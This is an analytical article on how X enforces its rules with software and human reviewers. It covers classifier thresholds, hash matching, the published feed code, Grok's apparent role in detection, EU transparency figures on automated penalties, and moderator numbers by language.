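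No platform could read every post, but critics want people to handle reports and appeals, which are far fewer, at least in the EU. Between 21 October 2023 and 31 March 2024, X received 238,108 reports of illegal content in the EU, or almost 1,500 a day. At five minutes each, they would occupy about 15 reviewers a day. X resolved more than 99 percent of such reports manually. The 343,652 complaints about penalties under X's own rules would have occupied another 22 reviewers. Some cases take much longer than five minutes, and these figures exclude ordinary user reports under X's own rules. Even so, the volume of posts is a poor reason for leaving appeals to software.

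The sides disagree about how often X's software and its reviewers judge the same posts correctly, in each language and under each rule, and how many violations both miss. They also disagree about how many penalties the software imposes alone, and whether someone who understands the language and context hears the appeals. Another dispute is whether X's models have become less accurate since the company cut the people who label their training data.

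## How X's automated enforcement works

X tests its software on a sample of posts or accounts before letting it penalise users without human review, then monitors its output and users' complaints for problems. X describes this procedure in its EU reports, and the code published in 2023 and 2026 gives a partial view of the models.

### From a new scam to an automatic penalty

Suppose spammers start promoting a fake giveaway from thousands of new accounts. X's quickest response is a heuristic, because a classifier would need labelled examples of a scam that is only hours old. According to X's report for April to September 2024, heuristics can match behaviour as well as text. A heuristic could therefore match dozens of accounts posting the same link within a minute.

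X also has classifiers for more familiar violations, some that analyse language and others that analyse pictures. They produce different kinds of output, so there is no single "violation score" attached to every post. People also search for violations, both periodically and during events such as elections.

When X's software flags something, X either sends it to a reviewer or applies a penalty automatically. Before allowing automatic penalties, X has reviewers who know the relevant policy check what it calls a statistically significant sample, item by item, to confirm the system's precision. X also estimates how many posts or accounts the system will affect, which it calls "sizing". If the sample meets "an acceptable standard of accuracy", X switches the system on.

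X has not said how large these samples are or what standard they must meet. If reviewers checked 400 flagged posts and found 380 violations, the estimated precision would be 95 percent, give or take about two points. That would be a reasonable test of the system as a whole. But if one flagged post in a hundred was in Polish, the sample would contain about four Polish posts, and misjudging all four would lower the overall figure by only one point. X would need a separate sample for each language to detect such a problem.

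After launch, X looks for spikes or dips in volume compared with the sizing estimate, and for significant changes in how often users complain or how often those complaints succeed. Either should prompt its engineers and data scientists to investigate and adjust the system. Suppose X expected the giveaway heuristic to suspend 10,000 accounts a day and it suspends 90,000. The spammers may have expanded, or the phrase may have become a joke that ordinary users are repeating. X hasn't said whether the system keeps suspending accounts while engineers investigate.

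These alarms respond to changes, so a system that has wrongly suspended the same number of people every day since its launch would trigger neither.

X also lets software close some user reports of illegal content without human review. According to X's April 2024 report, this happens only if the reporter can no longer see the content or "displays bad actor patterns". The second condition depends on the reporter's behavior rather than the content, so the software could close a report of a real threat if X has wrongly marked the reporter as a bad actor.

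### What "historical accuracy" adds

X wrote in April 2024 that it acted automatically on some flagged content "based on model output". In the next report, X changed this to "based on the historical accuracy of the model's output". The later wording describes a better rule, because a model's score may not match its accuracy. Of the posts that a classifier scores at 0.97, for example, only 80 percent might break a rule. X can measure this by comparing past scores with reviewers' decisions, and can then allow automatic penalties only where the model has usually been right.

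The new wording probably doesn't reflect a new practice, since both reports describe the same precision test before launch. X also changed "content that violates" its rules to "content that we believe violates" them, which suggests that it was only making the text more careful.

Past accuracy is a good guide to future accuracy only while new posts resemble old ones, and spammers change their methods to avoid that resemblance. Accuracy also becomes harder to track once software acts alone, because X then learns of mistakes mainly from appeals and from any decisions it still sends to people for checking.

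### Where to set the threshold

The following example is invented. A spam classifier flags one million accounts and gives each a score between 0.5 and 1. Careful checks establish what the accounts really are:

- Of the 400,000 accounts that score 0.95 or more, 99 percent are spammers.
- Of the 300,000 that score between 0.8 and 0.95, 90 percent are spammers.
- Of the 300,000 that score below 0.8, 60 percent are spammers.

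X must choose the score at which software suspends an account without human review.

| Lowest score that leads to suspension | Accounts suspended | Genuine users suspended | Flagged spammers left alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 154,000 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 700,000 | 34,000 | 180,000 |
| 0.95 | 400,000 | 4,000 | 450,000 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 spares 120,000 genuine users from suspension but lets 180,000 spammers stay, or 1.5 spammers for each user spared. Raising it again to 0.95 spares only 30,000 more users and lets another 270,000 spammers stay, or nine for each user. The fewer genuine users X suspends, the more spammers it has to let stay to spare one more. Choosing 0.95 over 0.8 would make sense only if X considered one wrongful suspension worse than nine missed spammers.

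X could strike a better compromise by using human reviewers. It could suspend the 400,000 highest-scoring accounts automatically, leave the lowest band alone, and send the 300,000 in the middle to reviewers. At one minute per account, the reviews would take 625 eight-hour shifts. If the reviewers were right 95 percent of the time, X would suspend 5,500 genuine users in all and leave 193,500 flagged spammers alone. Compared with automatic suspension at 0.8, this would spare 28,500 genuine users but leave 13,500 more spammers alone.

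Fernández described much the same arrangement to MPs. If X cuts the reviewers, it must either penalise more of the uncertain cases in the middle band automatically or leave more of them alone. The best argument for X's approach is that better software would shrink the middle band, but cutting staff doesn't make the cases in it easier to judge.

The calculation also depends on the classifier staying as good as it was. If genuine users made up 3 percent of the highest band instead of 1 percent, X would wrongly suspend 12,000 of them at the strictest threshold, three times as many as before, even though precision in that band would fall only from 99 to 97 percent.

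### Matching known images

X looks for known child sexual abuse material by comparing the fingerprints of uploaded media with lists from the American clearing house, other non-profit groups, police forces and other platforms. It uses standard tools such as PhotoDNA, which Microsoft helped to develop.

PhotoDNA computes a fingerprint, or hash, from the pattern of light and dark across a picture, so a resized or recompressed copy produces a similar result. An ordinary digital fingerprint, by contrast, changes completely if a single pixel changes. The software counts two fingerprints as a match if they are close enough, so even hash matching involves a threshold. Innocent pictures may match if the threshold is too loose, and a heavily edited copy of a known picture may get through if it is too tight.

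Even this method cannot find a new picture of abuse, including one generated by AI, because the fingerprint records how a particular picture looks, not what it shows. Having other pictures of the same child or room on the list does not help. Someone has to find the new picture and confirm what it is before an organisation can add it to a list. Every platform that uses the list can then catch copies.

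X therefore needs other ways to find new material. Its heuristics and models flag possible child exploitation for reviewers. Manual decisions accounted for almost half of the suspensions for child exploitation in the April 2024 report.

### The models in Twitter's 2023 code

On 31 March 2023 Twitter published much of the code behind For You, the feed that users see by default. The public repository, *the-algorithm*, includes a folder called "trust-and-safety-models", and Twitter's notes to that folder list four classifiers. Two of them, pNSFWMedia and pNSFWText, look for adult pictures and adult text (NSFW stands for "not safe for work"). A third, pAbuse, looks for abuse that breaks Twitter's rules, including hate speech and targeted harassment.

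The fourth model, pToxicity, detects toxic content that Twitter said does not violate its terms. This "marginal content" includes insults and some kinds of harassment. A reply calling someone an idiot might score high for toxicity and low for abuse. A platform could use the toxicity score to show a reply lower in a conversation without punishing its author.

The code also shows that detecting a violation and limiting a post's reach are separate operations. Twitter described a "visibility filtering" library that combines a tweet's safety labels with flags on its author, the viewer's settings, and any relationship between author and viewer, such as a block. It also considers where the tweet would appear, such as in a timeline or on a profile. The library may drop the tweet or show it with a label or behind a warning. This helps explain how a post can be missing from one person's feed but still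 visible on its author's profile.

Twitter published the code for training the four classifiers, but not the trained classifiers or the tweets used to train them, so outsiders could not feed in a post and see how Twitter would have scored it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* points out a similar gap for the ranking models, and notes that Twitter could not release those models or their training data without violating users' privacy. Twitter suggested training on simulated data instead, which may show an engineer how to build such a system but shows little about how the real one treats people.

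Twitter also withheld "several more models and rules" because of the "adversarial nature" of the work, and removed part of the visibility filtering code. Social Media Today quotes Twitter's general explanation that it excluded code that would weaken its ability to protect the platform from bad actors. That is a fair reason to withhold some details, but it means the 2023 release offers evidence of what kinds of classifier Twitter had built and almost none of how well they worked.

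### The 2026 code and Grok's part in enforcement

In May 2026 Musk's company xAI published an expanded version of *x-algorithm*, the code for the For You feed. It includes a service called Grox, with classifiers that detect spam, sort posts into categories, and handle "PTOS policy enforcement", where TOS presumably stands for terms of service. Grox classifies posts as users create them, according to the newsletter helloai's walkthrough of the code, *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. Grox can also transcribe speech in videos, so that software can check what people say as well as what appears on screen, according to another newsletter, Machine Learning At Scale.

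xAI claimed in the release notes, which helloai quotes, to have eliminated "most heuristics" from how posts are ranked. A month earlier, Fernández had told MPs that X still used heuristics to moderate posts.

Ranking can reduce a post's reach even when X has not decided that it broke a rule. According to helloai, the main model predicts how likely each viewer is to take each of 19 actions, then combines the weighted probabilities into a score. Predicted likes and replies raise the score, while predicted blocks, mutes and reports lower it. A user whose post does badly may therefore suspect a secret penalty when the system has only predicted that people would dislike the post, because users can't easily tell the two apart.

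On 13 August 2026 X released 10 to 15 times more code than in its previous release, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. The new code includes the weights that the ranking system gives to different signals. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch interview in which Keith Coleman, a vice-president of product at X, said that people could now see "the systems that filter out potentially problematic, rule-violating content".

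Kumari reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post could violate its rules, so that bad actors could not use the information to evade them. This is the clearest evidence that Grok, or at least a model from the Grok family, has a part in moderation. It is also consistent with the May code. According to dicemanorama, an independent guide to that release, Grox uses Grok's vision-language model, which can interpret both text and pictures, to look for spam and safety violations.

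Grok therefore has a documented role in automated detection, but its role in automated enforcement is less certain. onyxdigital (2026), in *X's Reply-spam it's limited, you deserve to know why*, identifies a component in the August code that writes safety labels from Grox's results, and those labels can limit a reply's reach. This suggests that a prediction can lead to a restriction without a person deciding first. X has not confirmed this reading, and the withheld prompts, which are the instructions given to the language model, would greatly affect the system's decisions.

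None of these sources shows Grok suspending accounts, or shows what share of penalties begins with a prediction by Grok. X says the August release covers the code that affects a post's visibility in the For You feed, so it would be unlikely to show suspensions even if Grok made them. The public chatbot that answers users' questions on X is a separate use of the model. xAI publishes the prompts for that chatbot, but not the ones X uses to enforce its rules.

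### Finding chatbots that post replies

X's July 2026 campaign against chatbot replies shows why spam detection requires more than reading posts. A heuristic can easily catch a spammer who pastes the same advertisement under a thousand posts, but a chatbot can write a different, polite reply each time. Any one of those replies might have come from a person, so X has to look for evidence in how the account behaves or in what its owner does elsewhere.

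Nikita Bier, X's head of product, described the 42,000 removed accounts as "automating replies using chatbots". He said most were posting bland commentary about artificial intelligence to attract followers, so that AI companies would pay them for promotion. Straight Arrow's *Bots took over the internet* reports that Bier claimed to have "personally infiltrated every Telegram group" to find the accounts. The claim may be exaggerated, but it is consistent with X's EU reports, in which the company says that people investigate evasion using information from inside and outside the platform.

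The campaign seems to have combined such investigation with rapid changes to the software. X could learn from a Telegram group which tool the spammers were using, find accounts that behaved as if they used it, and write a heuristic to catch the rest. This sequence is inferred, because X has not explained how it identified the accounts. When the spammers adapt, X has to repeat the process. Search Engine Journal gives the example of a spammer who changed methods 40 times in six months, or about once every four or five days.

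The code that X released three weeks later includes a system that determines whether a reply counts as coordinated spam and whether to attach a label that can limit its reach, as onyxdigital explains in *Demoted, but not labelled*. In a longer analysis, the blogger finds a threshold of 1,000 followers and exemptions for government accounts and accounts with a high reputation score. The exemptions make sense if prominent accounts rarely run reply bots. They also mean that X's mistakes will mainly affect people with little standing on the platform, who may find it hardest to get anyone's attention.

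There is no evidence that this system found the 42,000 accounts, and limiting a reply's reach is a much milder penalty than removing its author. Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University who studies bots, told Straight Arrow that the campaign was probably "a tiny drop in the ocean", because Twitter used to suspend more accounts than that every week. At the rate of spam suspensions that Fernández reported for the year to September 2024, X would suspend 42,000 accounts in about 47 minutes. Bier's team was dealing with an unusually difficult kind of spam, and its methods may be very different from those behind the other suspensions.

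### What outsiders still cannot check

X's reports and published code leave out most of the thresholds at which software may act alone. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists several severity cut-offs that X replaced with the number 9.99. Without the real values, a reader can follow the code up to a decision but cannot tell which posts would fall above or below the cut-off. Outsiders also lack the labelled posts X used to train its models, so they cannot tell how many examples came from small languages or whether the labellers understood the slang.

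The most important omission from what X discloses is how accurate its models are in live use. X says its models must pass a test before launch, but it does not publish each model's precision or miss rate by policy and language. The appeal and overturn rates in its EU reports are not a substitute, partly because they combine many systems.

Nobody outside X can confirm that the public code matches what the company runs, as several Slashdot readers pointed out. X's new "Under the Hood" page may eventually help, because it lets selected users download a list of the labels on their posts and accounts, which they could compare with the published rules. In September 2026 X extended the page to cover posts whose visibility it had reduced because of local law (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*). But the pilot began with randomly chosen accounts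 that were at least a year old and had posted at least ten times in the previous month. This excluded new accounts, which anti-spam systems have good reason to check most closely.

Like all other large platforms, X does not publish the prompts or trained models it uses in moderation, according to the blogger onyxdigital, although the smaller network Bluesky has released the labelling tool its moderators use. The blogger also argues that the DSA requires a description of automated moderation and indicators of its accuracy, but not source code.

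X can reasonably argue that spammers would exploit its thresholds and prompts if it published them. If X suspended accounts that scored 0.95 or higher, for example, spammers would adjust their behaviour until they scored 0.94. This argument is much weaker for accuracy figures. A spammer who learned that a model was right 95 percent of the time in German and 75 percent in Polish would not learn how to word the next post. At most he might switch to Polish, but he could have discovered that weakness by experiment.

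## How much of X's enforcement happens without a human decision

Between 21 October 2023 and 31 March 2024, software acting alone made 95 percent of X's account suspensions in the EU, applied 87 percent of its restricted reach labels and carried out 36 percent of its content removals. All three figures come from the same report, and citing only one would be misleading. Nearly all the suspensions were for spam, and all the automated labels were for hateful conduct.

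In its April 2024 report, X sorts penalties into "Auto-Enforced" and "Manually Enforced". Some tables add a column for violations that X found without a user's report but a person then judged, so only the "Auto-Enforced" column counts automated enforcement.

### Suspensions, labels and removals

X suspended 11,562,602 accounts in the EU during those 163 days, and software made 10,997,059 of the suspensions. But 10,840,796 of the automated ones fell under the policy on platform manipulation and spam. Outside that policy, software made 156,263 of 328,312 suspensions, or 48 percent.

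A count of penalties that no person has looked at should include spam, since software can mistake a genuine user for a spammer. But including spam mostly obscures whether software has taken over decisions that people used to make, because Twitter was already locking suspicious accounts automatically in 2020.

The 48 percent figure is uncertain because it includes 46,376 automated suspensions in a category called "Other", which X uses when "workflow exceptions and tooling inconsistencies" prevent it from saying which policy the account violated. X therefore could not name the rule behind 30 percent of its automated suspensions outside spam. If everything in "Other" was spam, the automated share of the remaining suspensions would be 39 percent.

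The use of automation in content removals also varied widely by policy. Violent speech and sensitive media (X's name for adult and graphic material) made up 98 percent of automated removals. Under all other policies combined, software removed 3,767 items out of 135,776, less than 3 percent.

| EU penalties, 21 October 2023 to 31 March 2024 | Automated | Total | Automated share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
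| All suspensions | 10,997,059 | 11,562,602 | 95% |
| Suspensions except spam | 156,263 | 328,312 | 48% |
| Restricted reach labels | 437,410 | 502,920 | 87% |
| Content removals | 175,968 | 483,591 | 36% |
| All three penalties | 11,610,437 | 12,549,113 | 93% |
| All three penalties except spam | 769,641 | 1,314,823 | 59% |

For most purposes 59 percent is probably the best single figure, although it counts a lost account and a labelled post as equals.

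### One rule, several penalties

Under X's hateful conduct policy, the share of enforcement that happens without a human decision depends heavily on the penalty. Software applied 437,410 of the 475,708 reach labels, or 92 percent, but only 100 of the 3,598 removals and none of the 714 suspensions. X can truthfully say that nobody in the EU lost an account for hateful conduct without a human decision, even though software alone imposed 91 percent of all penalties under the policy.

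This fits the principle that Fernández described to MPs, since a label is easier to reverse than a suspension.

The principle does not fully explain enforcement of the violent speech policy, though. Software removed 102,313 of the 194,657 items removed under that policy, but people applied all 5,359 reach labels, the milder penalty. Perhaps X removes outright the threats that software recognises most reliably, such as an explicit wish that somebody be killed, while the borderline cases that get a label need a person to read them. X's tables do not describe the posts, so they cannot be used to check this.

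People made almost every decision about abuse and harassment. They applied all 21,853 labels and decided all but 690 of the 92,939 removals and all but three of the 40,577 suspensions. Abuse often depends on who is talking to whom, and in early 2024 X evidently did not trust its software to judge that without a person.

Twitter promised in 2020 not to suspend anyone permanently based on software alone. X was still, in effect, keeping that promise for abuse, hateful conduct and violent speech, but not for child exploitation, where software made 90,438 of 166,970 suspensions.

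Between October 2023 and March 2024, software made 1,925 of the 5,931 suspensions under X's policy on violent and hateful entities, about a third. X's *TERREG Report 2025* says that technology and internal tools proactively flag the "vast majority" of the accounts X suspends for affiliation with violent entities, but a person may still decide what to do about a flag. X's descriptions of its detection can therefore make its enforcement sound more automated than it was.

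The tables also omit every decision to take no action, so the shares show only who penalizes users. A reviewer who finds a flagged post harmless adds nothing to the count, and neither does a classifier that gives a post a low score. If the tables included these decisions, software would account for nearly all of the total, because most posts never reach a reviewer.

### Reports of illegal content

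People still handled nearly all the reports of illegal content that X received under the DSA. In the period to March 2024, they closed 243,830 reports and software closed 1,764, or 0.7 percent of the total. Software may close a report only when the reporter can no longer see the content or X regards the reporter as a bad actor. About two-thirds of the automatic closures concerned scams and fraud, and all but 17 ended with no violation found.

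X lists penalties from these reports separately from its other penalties, so the two totals can be added without double counting. People closed nearly all of the roughly 115,000 reports that led to action, and including those reports lowers the automated share of non-spam enforcement from 59 to 54 percent.

From April to September 2024, X automatically closed about 3,300 notices, or about 1 percent of the roughly 278,000 it received. Nearly 3,000 of those closures concerned the protection of minors, equal to about one in seven of the notices X received on that subject. These closures may have been harmless, because X may already have suspended the reported accounts for child exploitation, which would have hidden their posts. It would be more worrying if X had closed many of the notices because it distrusted the reporters. X does not say how many it closed for each reason.

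### What changed by September 2024

X's first DSA report covered 28 August to 20 October 2023. According to *The DSA Transparency Database*, X reported about 2 million actions on accounts, 74.3 percent of them automated, and 56,000 actions on content, 36.5 percent of them automated. "Actions on accounts" may not mean quite the same thing as suspensions, so these figures are only roughly comparable with the later ones.

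For April to September 2024, X broke its figures down by country without giving EU totals. Across all the countries listed, software made 80,203,089 of 80,350,234 suspensions, or 99.8 percent, and 210,409 of 520,865 content removals, or 40 percent. In about a year, the automated share of account penalties rose from 74 percent to nearly 100 percent, while the automated share for content hardly changed.

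Spam suspensions account for almost all of the rise after March 2024. X suspended about 69,000 accounts a day for spam between October and March and about 437,000 a day between April and September. If X had handled every other suspension as before, the automated share would still have been 99.8 percent. The jump could have come from a wave of spam, a better detector or a new way of counting, none of which would show that software had taken over more difficult decisions.

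Excluding spam, the automated share across all three penalties was 59 percent in October to March and 57 percent in April to September. People imposed roughly 3,300 non-spam penalties a day in both periods, but there were large changes under particular policies.

| Policy and penalty in the EU | Automated, October 2023 to March 2024 | Automated, April to September 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Child exploitation: suspensions | 54% | 96% |
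| Violent and hateful entities: suspensions | 32% | 92% |
| Misleading identities: suspensions | 58% | 77% |
| Sensitive media: removals | 46% | 79% |
| Violent speech: removals | 53% | 51% |
| Hateful conduct: reach labels | 92% | 71% |
| Hateful conduct: suspensions | 0% | 0% |
| Violent speech: suspensions | 0% | 0% |

The most striking change is in suspensions for child exploitation. People made 76,532 of them between October and March but about 5,500 between April and September, although the later period was longer. Software made about 149,000. Known images are the easiest material to detect automatically, so X may have stopped asking people to confirm matches that were almost always right. But if the earlier human decisions included ambiguous accounts, software was then deciding those too. The table doesn't separate matches with known images from predictions about new ones.

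X's totals also differ slightly within the same report. The text gives 159,011 suspensions for child exploitation, while the country figures add up to about 154,600. This 3 percent gap is far too small to account for the change.

Reach labels for hateful conduct, by contrast, became less automated. Automated labels fell from 437,410 to 271,531, while those applied by people almost tripled, from 38,298 to about 111,000. Most of the human labels followed user reports. X may have raised the score at which its software acts, replaced a poor heuristic, or asked reviewers to use labels more often. Whatever the reason, the change is evidence against the idea that X has steadily removed people from every kind of decision.

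People also continued to make nearly all suspensions for the violations that depend most on what a post means. They made all 624 suspensions for hateful conduct and all of the nearly 18,000 for violent speech. Software made only ten of the roughly 53,000 for abuse and harassment.

### Differences between countries

Software made 64 percent of the removals for violent speech in France but only 34 percent in Germany, a difference that an EU total would hide. Manual removals nearly always began with a user's report, so Germans may have reported more of the threats they saw. X's software may also have been better at recognising threats in French than in German. The number of removals isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

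Software applied about 11 reach labels for hateful conduct per 1,000 logged-in users in Ireland, three in France and two in Italy. Reviewers also applied more labels per user in Ireland than in Italy, but the gap was smaller. A model that works best in English would be expected to produce this pattern, although users in Ireland may also have posted more of what X labels. If language is the cause, users in Ireland were more exposed to automated mistakes, and users in Italy had to rely more on other people to report hateful posts.

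### Changes in X's categories

X reorganised its tables between the two 2024 reports, so some apparent changes in practice may come from the new layout. The report for April to September separates how X found a violation ("Own Initiative" or "User Report") from how it decided on the penalty ("Automated Means" or "Manual Review"). X explains in a note that it had previously put some child exploitation cases under user reports although its own detection had played a part. It reclassified about 4,700 human decisions for this reason. This changes how X says it found the accounts, but it should not change whether a person made the decision.

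The figures for sensitive media are harder to interpret. X listed 31,561 removals between October and March that it had detected itself and a person had then decided, but only seven between April and September. X could have stopped sending its own flags on adult and graphic material to reviewers, which would explain why the automated share rose from 46 to 79 percent. Or it could have started recording the same work in another row. The rise can be taken at face value only if X used the categories consistently.

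A count of automated penalties is also a poor measure of the human work behind them, because X's labels show only whether a person decided each case. An investigator might spend a week studying a ring of spammers and write a heuristic that suspends 10,000 accounts, and X would record 10,000 automated suspensions. A suspension counts as manual even if a reviewer approved a software flag after a two-second glance.

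### Why the global total is smaller

X's first global transparency report since Musk bought the company, published in September 2024, listed 5,296,870 suspended accounts for January to June 2024. *Account suspensions have tripled on X since Elon Musk took over* (Morris, 2024) compared this with the corresponding figure from before the takeover. Yet X had already reported 11,562,602 suspensions in the EU alone, over a period almost three weeks shorter.

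The likely explanation is that the global total of 5.3 million leaves out spam. Fernández's figure of 465.9 million spam suspensions covers the year to September 2024, which includes all six months of the global report. The global total could include spam only if X suspended hardly any spammers in those six months, and the EU figures show that it did not. Outside spam, X was suspending about 370,000 EU accounts per half-year, which fits easily within 5.3 million.

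The global report probably omits well over nine-tenths of X's suspensions. Leaving out spam is defensible, because it would swamp everything else, but the omission has caused confusion. Dividing the EU's 10,997,059 automated suspensions by the global total, for example, gives an impossible automation rate of more than 200 percent.

The tripling leaves out 2023. Digiday pointed out that the global report had no data for the period since Twitter's last report. Yaccarino had told senators that X suspended 12.4 million accounts in 2023 for child exploitation alone, an average of 6.2 million per half-year. X's total for every policy except spam in early 2024 was lower than that. Suspensions had risen a great deal since 2022 but apparently fallen since 2023. Neither comparison shows how many suspensions a person decided.

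### What X told the EU database

X must also say in its statements of reasons in the EU database whether it used automation. For at least the first two months, X filed entries that contradicted its own reports.

Amaury Trujillo and two colleagues at Italy's National Research Council analysed all 195.61 million entries from eight large social media platforms between 25 September and 23 November 2023. Each entry records whether software detected the violation and whether the decision was fully, partially or not at all automated. The researchers tallied these records and compared them with each platform's latest transparency report.

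X filed 264,000 entries and said in every one that it had not used automation to detect the violation or to decide on the penalty. But Trujillo and colleagues noted that X, in its own report for a partly overlapping period, had described automatic action by its models and listed more than a million automated penalties.

They also thought that X had filed too few entries, since it had reported 2.05 million penalties in 54 days. X may have a reasonable defence, because the DSA does not require a statement of reasons for deceptive commercial content posted in high volume, and 1.89 million of the penalties were against accounts for spam and platform manipulation. If most of those qualified for the exemption, only about 160,000 other penalties remained, fewer than the entries X filed.

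The exemption for commercial spam does not explain X's answers about automation. In the same report, X said that it had automated about 20,000 of its 56,000 actions on content, and nearly 70 percent of the 56,000 concerned violent speech or abuse. Neither category is commercial spam, so some of the automated actions should have appeared in the database as automated.

X's other answers were equally odd. It described 99.8 percent of the content as "synthetic media", a category meant for content such as AI-generated pictures. It gave illegality as the ground for every penalty, although its own report mostly concerned breaches of X's rules. It also claimed to have acted on every item on the day its author created it, which is unlikely given that its reviewers judged 264,000 items by hand. The most natural explanation is that X's software filled in several compulsory fields with the same value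 each time, though the researchers could not see how X produced the entries.

Other platforms also gave inconsistent figures. TikTok marked 95 percent of its removals in the database as automated but put the figure at 45 percent for non-advertising content in its report for September 2023. Facebook reported that software had removed 94 percent of the unpaid content it took down, but marked no database entries as fully automated. Facebook might defend this by calling its decisions partially automated, because people check the system's accuracy, but X did not claim partial automation.

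The researchers judged X the least consistent of the eight platforms but called its transparency report arguably the most comprehensive. That is a good reason to prefer the report when estimating how much of its enforcement X automates, but the report could still be wrong, because X compiled both sets of figures.

The later paper *Trading nuance for scale*, by Charis Papaevangelou and Fabio Votta of the University of Amsterdam, cites two other 2023 studies, by Dergacheva and colleagues and by Drolsbach and Pröllochs. Both also found that X claimed in its early database entries to moderate only by hand, while acknowledging automated tools in its reports.

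Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million entries from the same eight platforms, covering 25 September 2023 to 25 January 2024. They found that the platforms had automated the vast majority of decisions, and that automated decisions tended to come faster. These findings provide almost no evidence about X, because its decisions barely affect a total for all eight platforms. In Trujillo's sample, X supplied only 0.14 percent of the entries, while TikTok supplied 53 percent.

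The database also did not require platforms to report the language of the content, and none of the eight did. Even accurate entries would therefore not have shown whether X was leaving Polish posts to software while people handled English ones.

### The 2025 and 2026 reports

The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists four more reports from X, published in April and October 2025 and in February and August 2026. The shares above end in September 2024, so they do not show how X divides the work between people and automation now that it also moderates with large language models.

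*Overview of the Latest DSA Transparency Reports from VLOPs* (very large online platforms), by the anti-hate network INACH, found that X's April 2025 report did not meaningfully connect the number of reports of illegal hate speech with the number of items removed. Without that connection, readers can't tell how many reported posts stayed up, which makes the number of hateful posts removed by software much less useful. In its fuller comparison of the platforms, INACH concluded that outside groups still had to do their own monitoring.

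The February 2026 report was the first in a format that the EU now requires of every platform. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, the largest platforms must report on January to June by the end of August and on July to December by the end of February. They must break their figures down by type of content, country and month. X's 2024 reports ended in March and September, so comparisons with the 2026 reports should use daily rates.

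The monthly figures should make sudden changes easier to understand. Monthly totals would show whether the 80 million suspensions for spam between April and September 2024 came at a steady rate or mostly in one purge, which a six-month total can't show.

The new categories are a bigger obstacle to comparison. In 2024 X sorted penalties by its own policies, such as "Hateful Conduct" and "Platform Manipulation & Spam". The common format uses EU categories, which include cyber violence, the protection of minors, and scams and fraud. A suspension for child exploitation probably belongs under the protection of minors, but that category may also include other violations. A hateful post might fit more than one category.

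Spam matters most because the automated share depends heavily on whether it is included. Between April and September 2024, X made about 2,000 suspensions for financial scams and nearly 80 million for spam. If X counted spam under scams and fraud, the combined category would look almost completely automated even if people had decided every financial scam case. Anyone extending the series beyond 2024 therefore needs to check where X counts spam before comparing percentages.

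The European Commission says the common format's categories now match those in the database of statements of reasons. This makes it easier to check X's reports against the database. If X reports automated penalties in the category "protection of minors" for a given month, researchers can look up that month's database entries in the same category and see whether X still claims that humans decided them all.

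## How many moderators X has and which languages they read

X reported 2,294 people in content moderation in late 2023 and 1,275 a year later, a fall of 44 percent. Most of those who remained worked mainly in English. For 19 of the other 23 official EU languages, X listed no more than two people, and often none.

### The headcount in 2023 and 2024

The DSA obliges the largest platforms to describe their moderation teams, including their qualifications and languages, at least every six months.

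| X's report | Period covered | People in content moderation | Change |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| November 2023 | 28 August to 20 October 2023 | 2,294 | |
| April 2024, as corrected on 31 May 2024 | 21 October 2023 to 31 March 2024 | 1,726 | −25% |
| October 2024 | 1 April to 30 September 2024 | 1,275 | −26% |

According to DutchNews' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023), X had a global team of 2,294 moderators, all of them proficient in English. Of these, 81 also spoke German, 52 French, 41 Portuguese and one Dutch. Adding these language figures to the 2,294 would count the same people twice.

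In its April 2024 report, X wrote that these people handle reports and complaints from around the world and are "not specifically designated to only work on EU matters". An English-speaking moderator may spend all day on posts from the United States or India, so the ratio of moderators to EU users is a poor measure of how well X staffs the EU. The total also doesn't separate X's employees from contractors or front-line reviewers from specialists, whereas the figures that Australia's regulator obtained do.

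In February 2024, Linda Yaccarino told US senators that X had about 2,300 employees and contractors in trust and safety, but X's corrected April DSA report lists 1,726 people in content moderation. Her figure may have included engineers and policy staff. It also nearly matches the count from the previous autumn, so she may have been using an old number.

X's team was smaller in late 2024, but more than half of its moderators had at least two years' experience in their current role. In its report for April to September, X listed 719 such people, who had therefore started before Musk's takeover or very soon after it, and 422 who had been in their role for up to a year. The full breakdown adds up to 1,329 people, 54 more than the stated team, so X may have counted some people twice or used different dates, but 719 is more than half of either total.

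Turnover was still heavy. About 900 people in the breakdown had been in their role for a year or more. If all of them were on the team of 2,294 in November 2023, roughly 1,400 members of that team had since left or changed roles.

The 1,275 figure can't be taken as X's current headcount, because the European Commission lists four later reports. Those reports may not be fully comparable with the earlier ones. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports in the EU's common format, for July to December 2025, and found problems of consistency and completeness at all eight platforms it studied. X was one of three platforms with unusually high user figures for some countries, which affects any calculation of users per moderator.

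### The Commission's request and X's correction

On 8 May 2024 the European Commission demanded detailed information and internal documents about X's moderation resources because X had cut its team of moderators by almost 20 percent since its previous report (European Commission, *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*, 2024). According to Kroet, the languages X's moderators no longer covered were Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian and Polish.

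On 31 May X corrected both its moderator total and its language table, which made the staff cut larger and the loss of languages smaller. A cut of almost 20 percent from 2,294 implies that X first reported slightly more than 1,835 people. The corrected total of 1,726 is a cut of 25 percent.

The corrected table, however, lists two people for Bulgarian, one for Latvian and one for Polish, so X still had moderators for three of the four languages it had supposedly abandoned. Croatian was still missing, and Dutch, which had one moderator in 2023, now had none. X's footnotes give the date of the correction but no reason for it.

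The dispute over lost languages was therefore about very few people. When only one moderator covers a language, a single resignation ends that coverage. Even before then, a moderator who works 40 hours a week is away for more than three-quarters of the week. X received 9,312 notices of illegal content from Poland in 163 days, or about 400 a week. If each took five minutes to review, the only Polish specialist would spend 33 hours a week on them and have seven left for every other report in Polish.

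### Primary and secondary languages

In the corrected April 2024 table, X gives each moderator one primary language, and the rows add up to 1,726. A moderator who works mainly in English but also reads Dutch would appear only under English. X evidently counted differently in 2023, when German speakers appeared under both German and English. The drops from 81 to 59 German speakers and from 41 to 16 Portuguese speakers may therefore be partly due to the new method.

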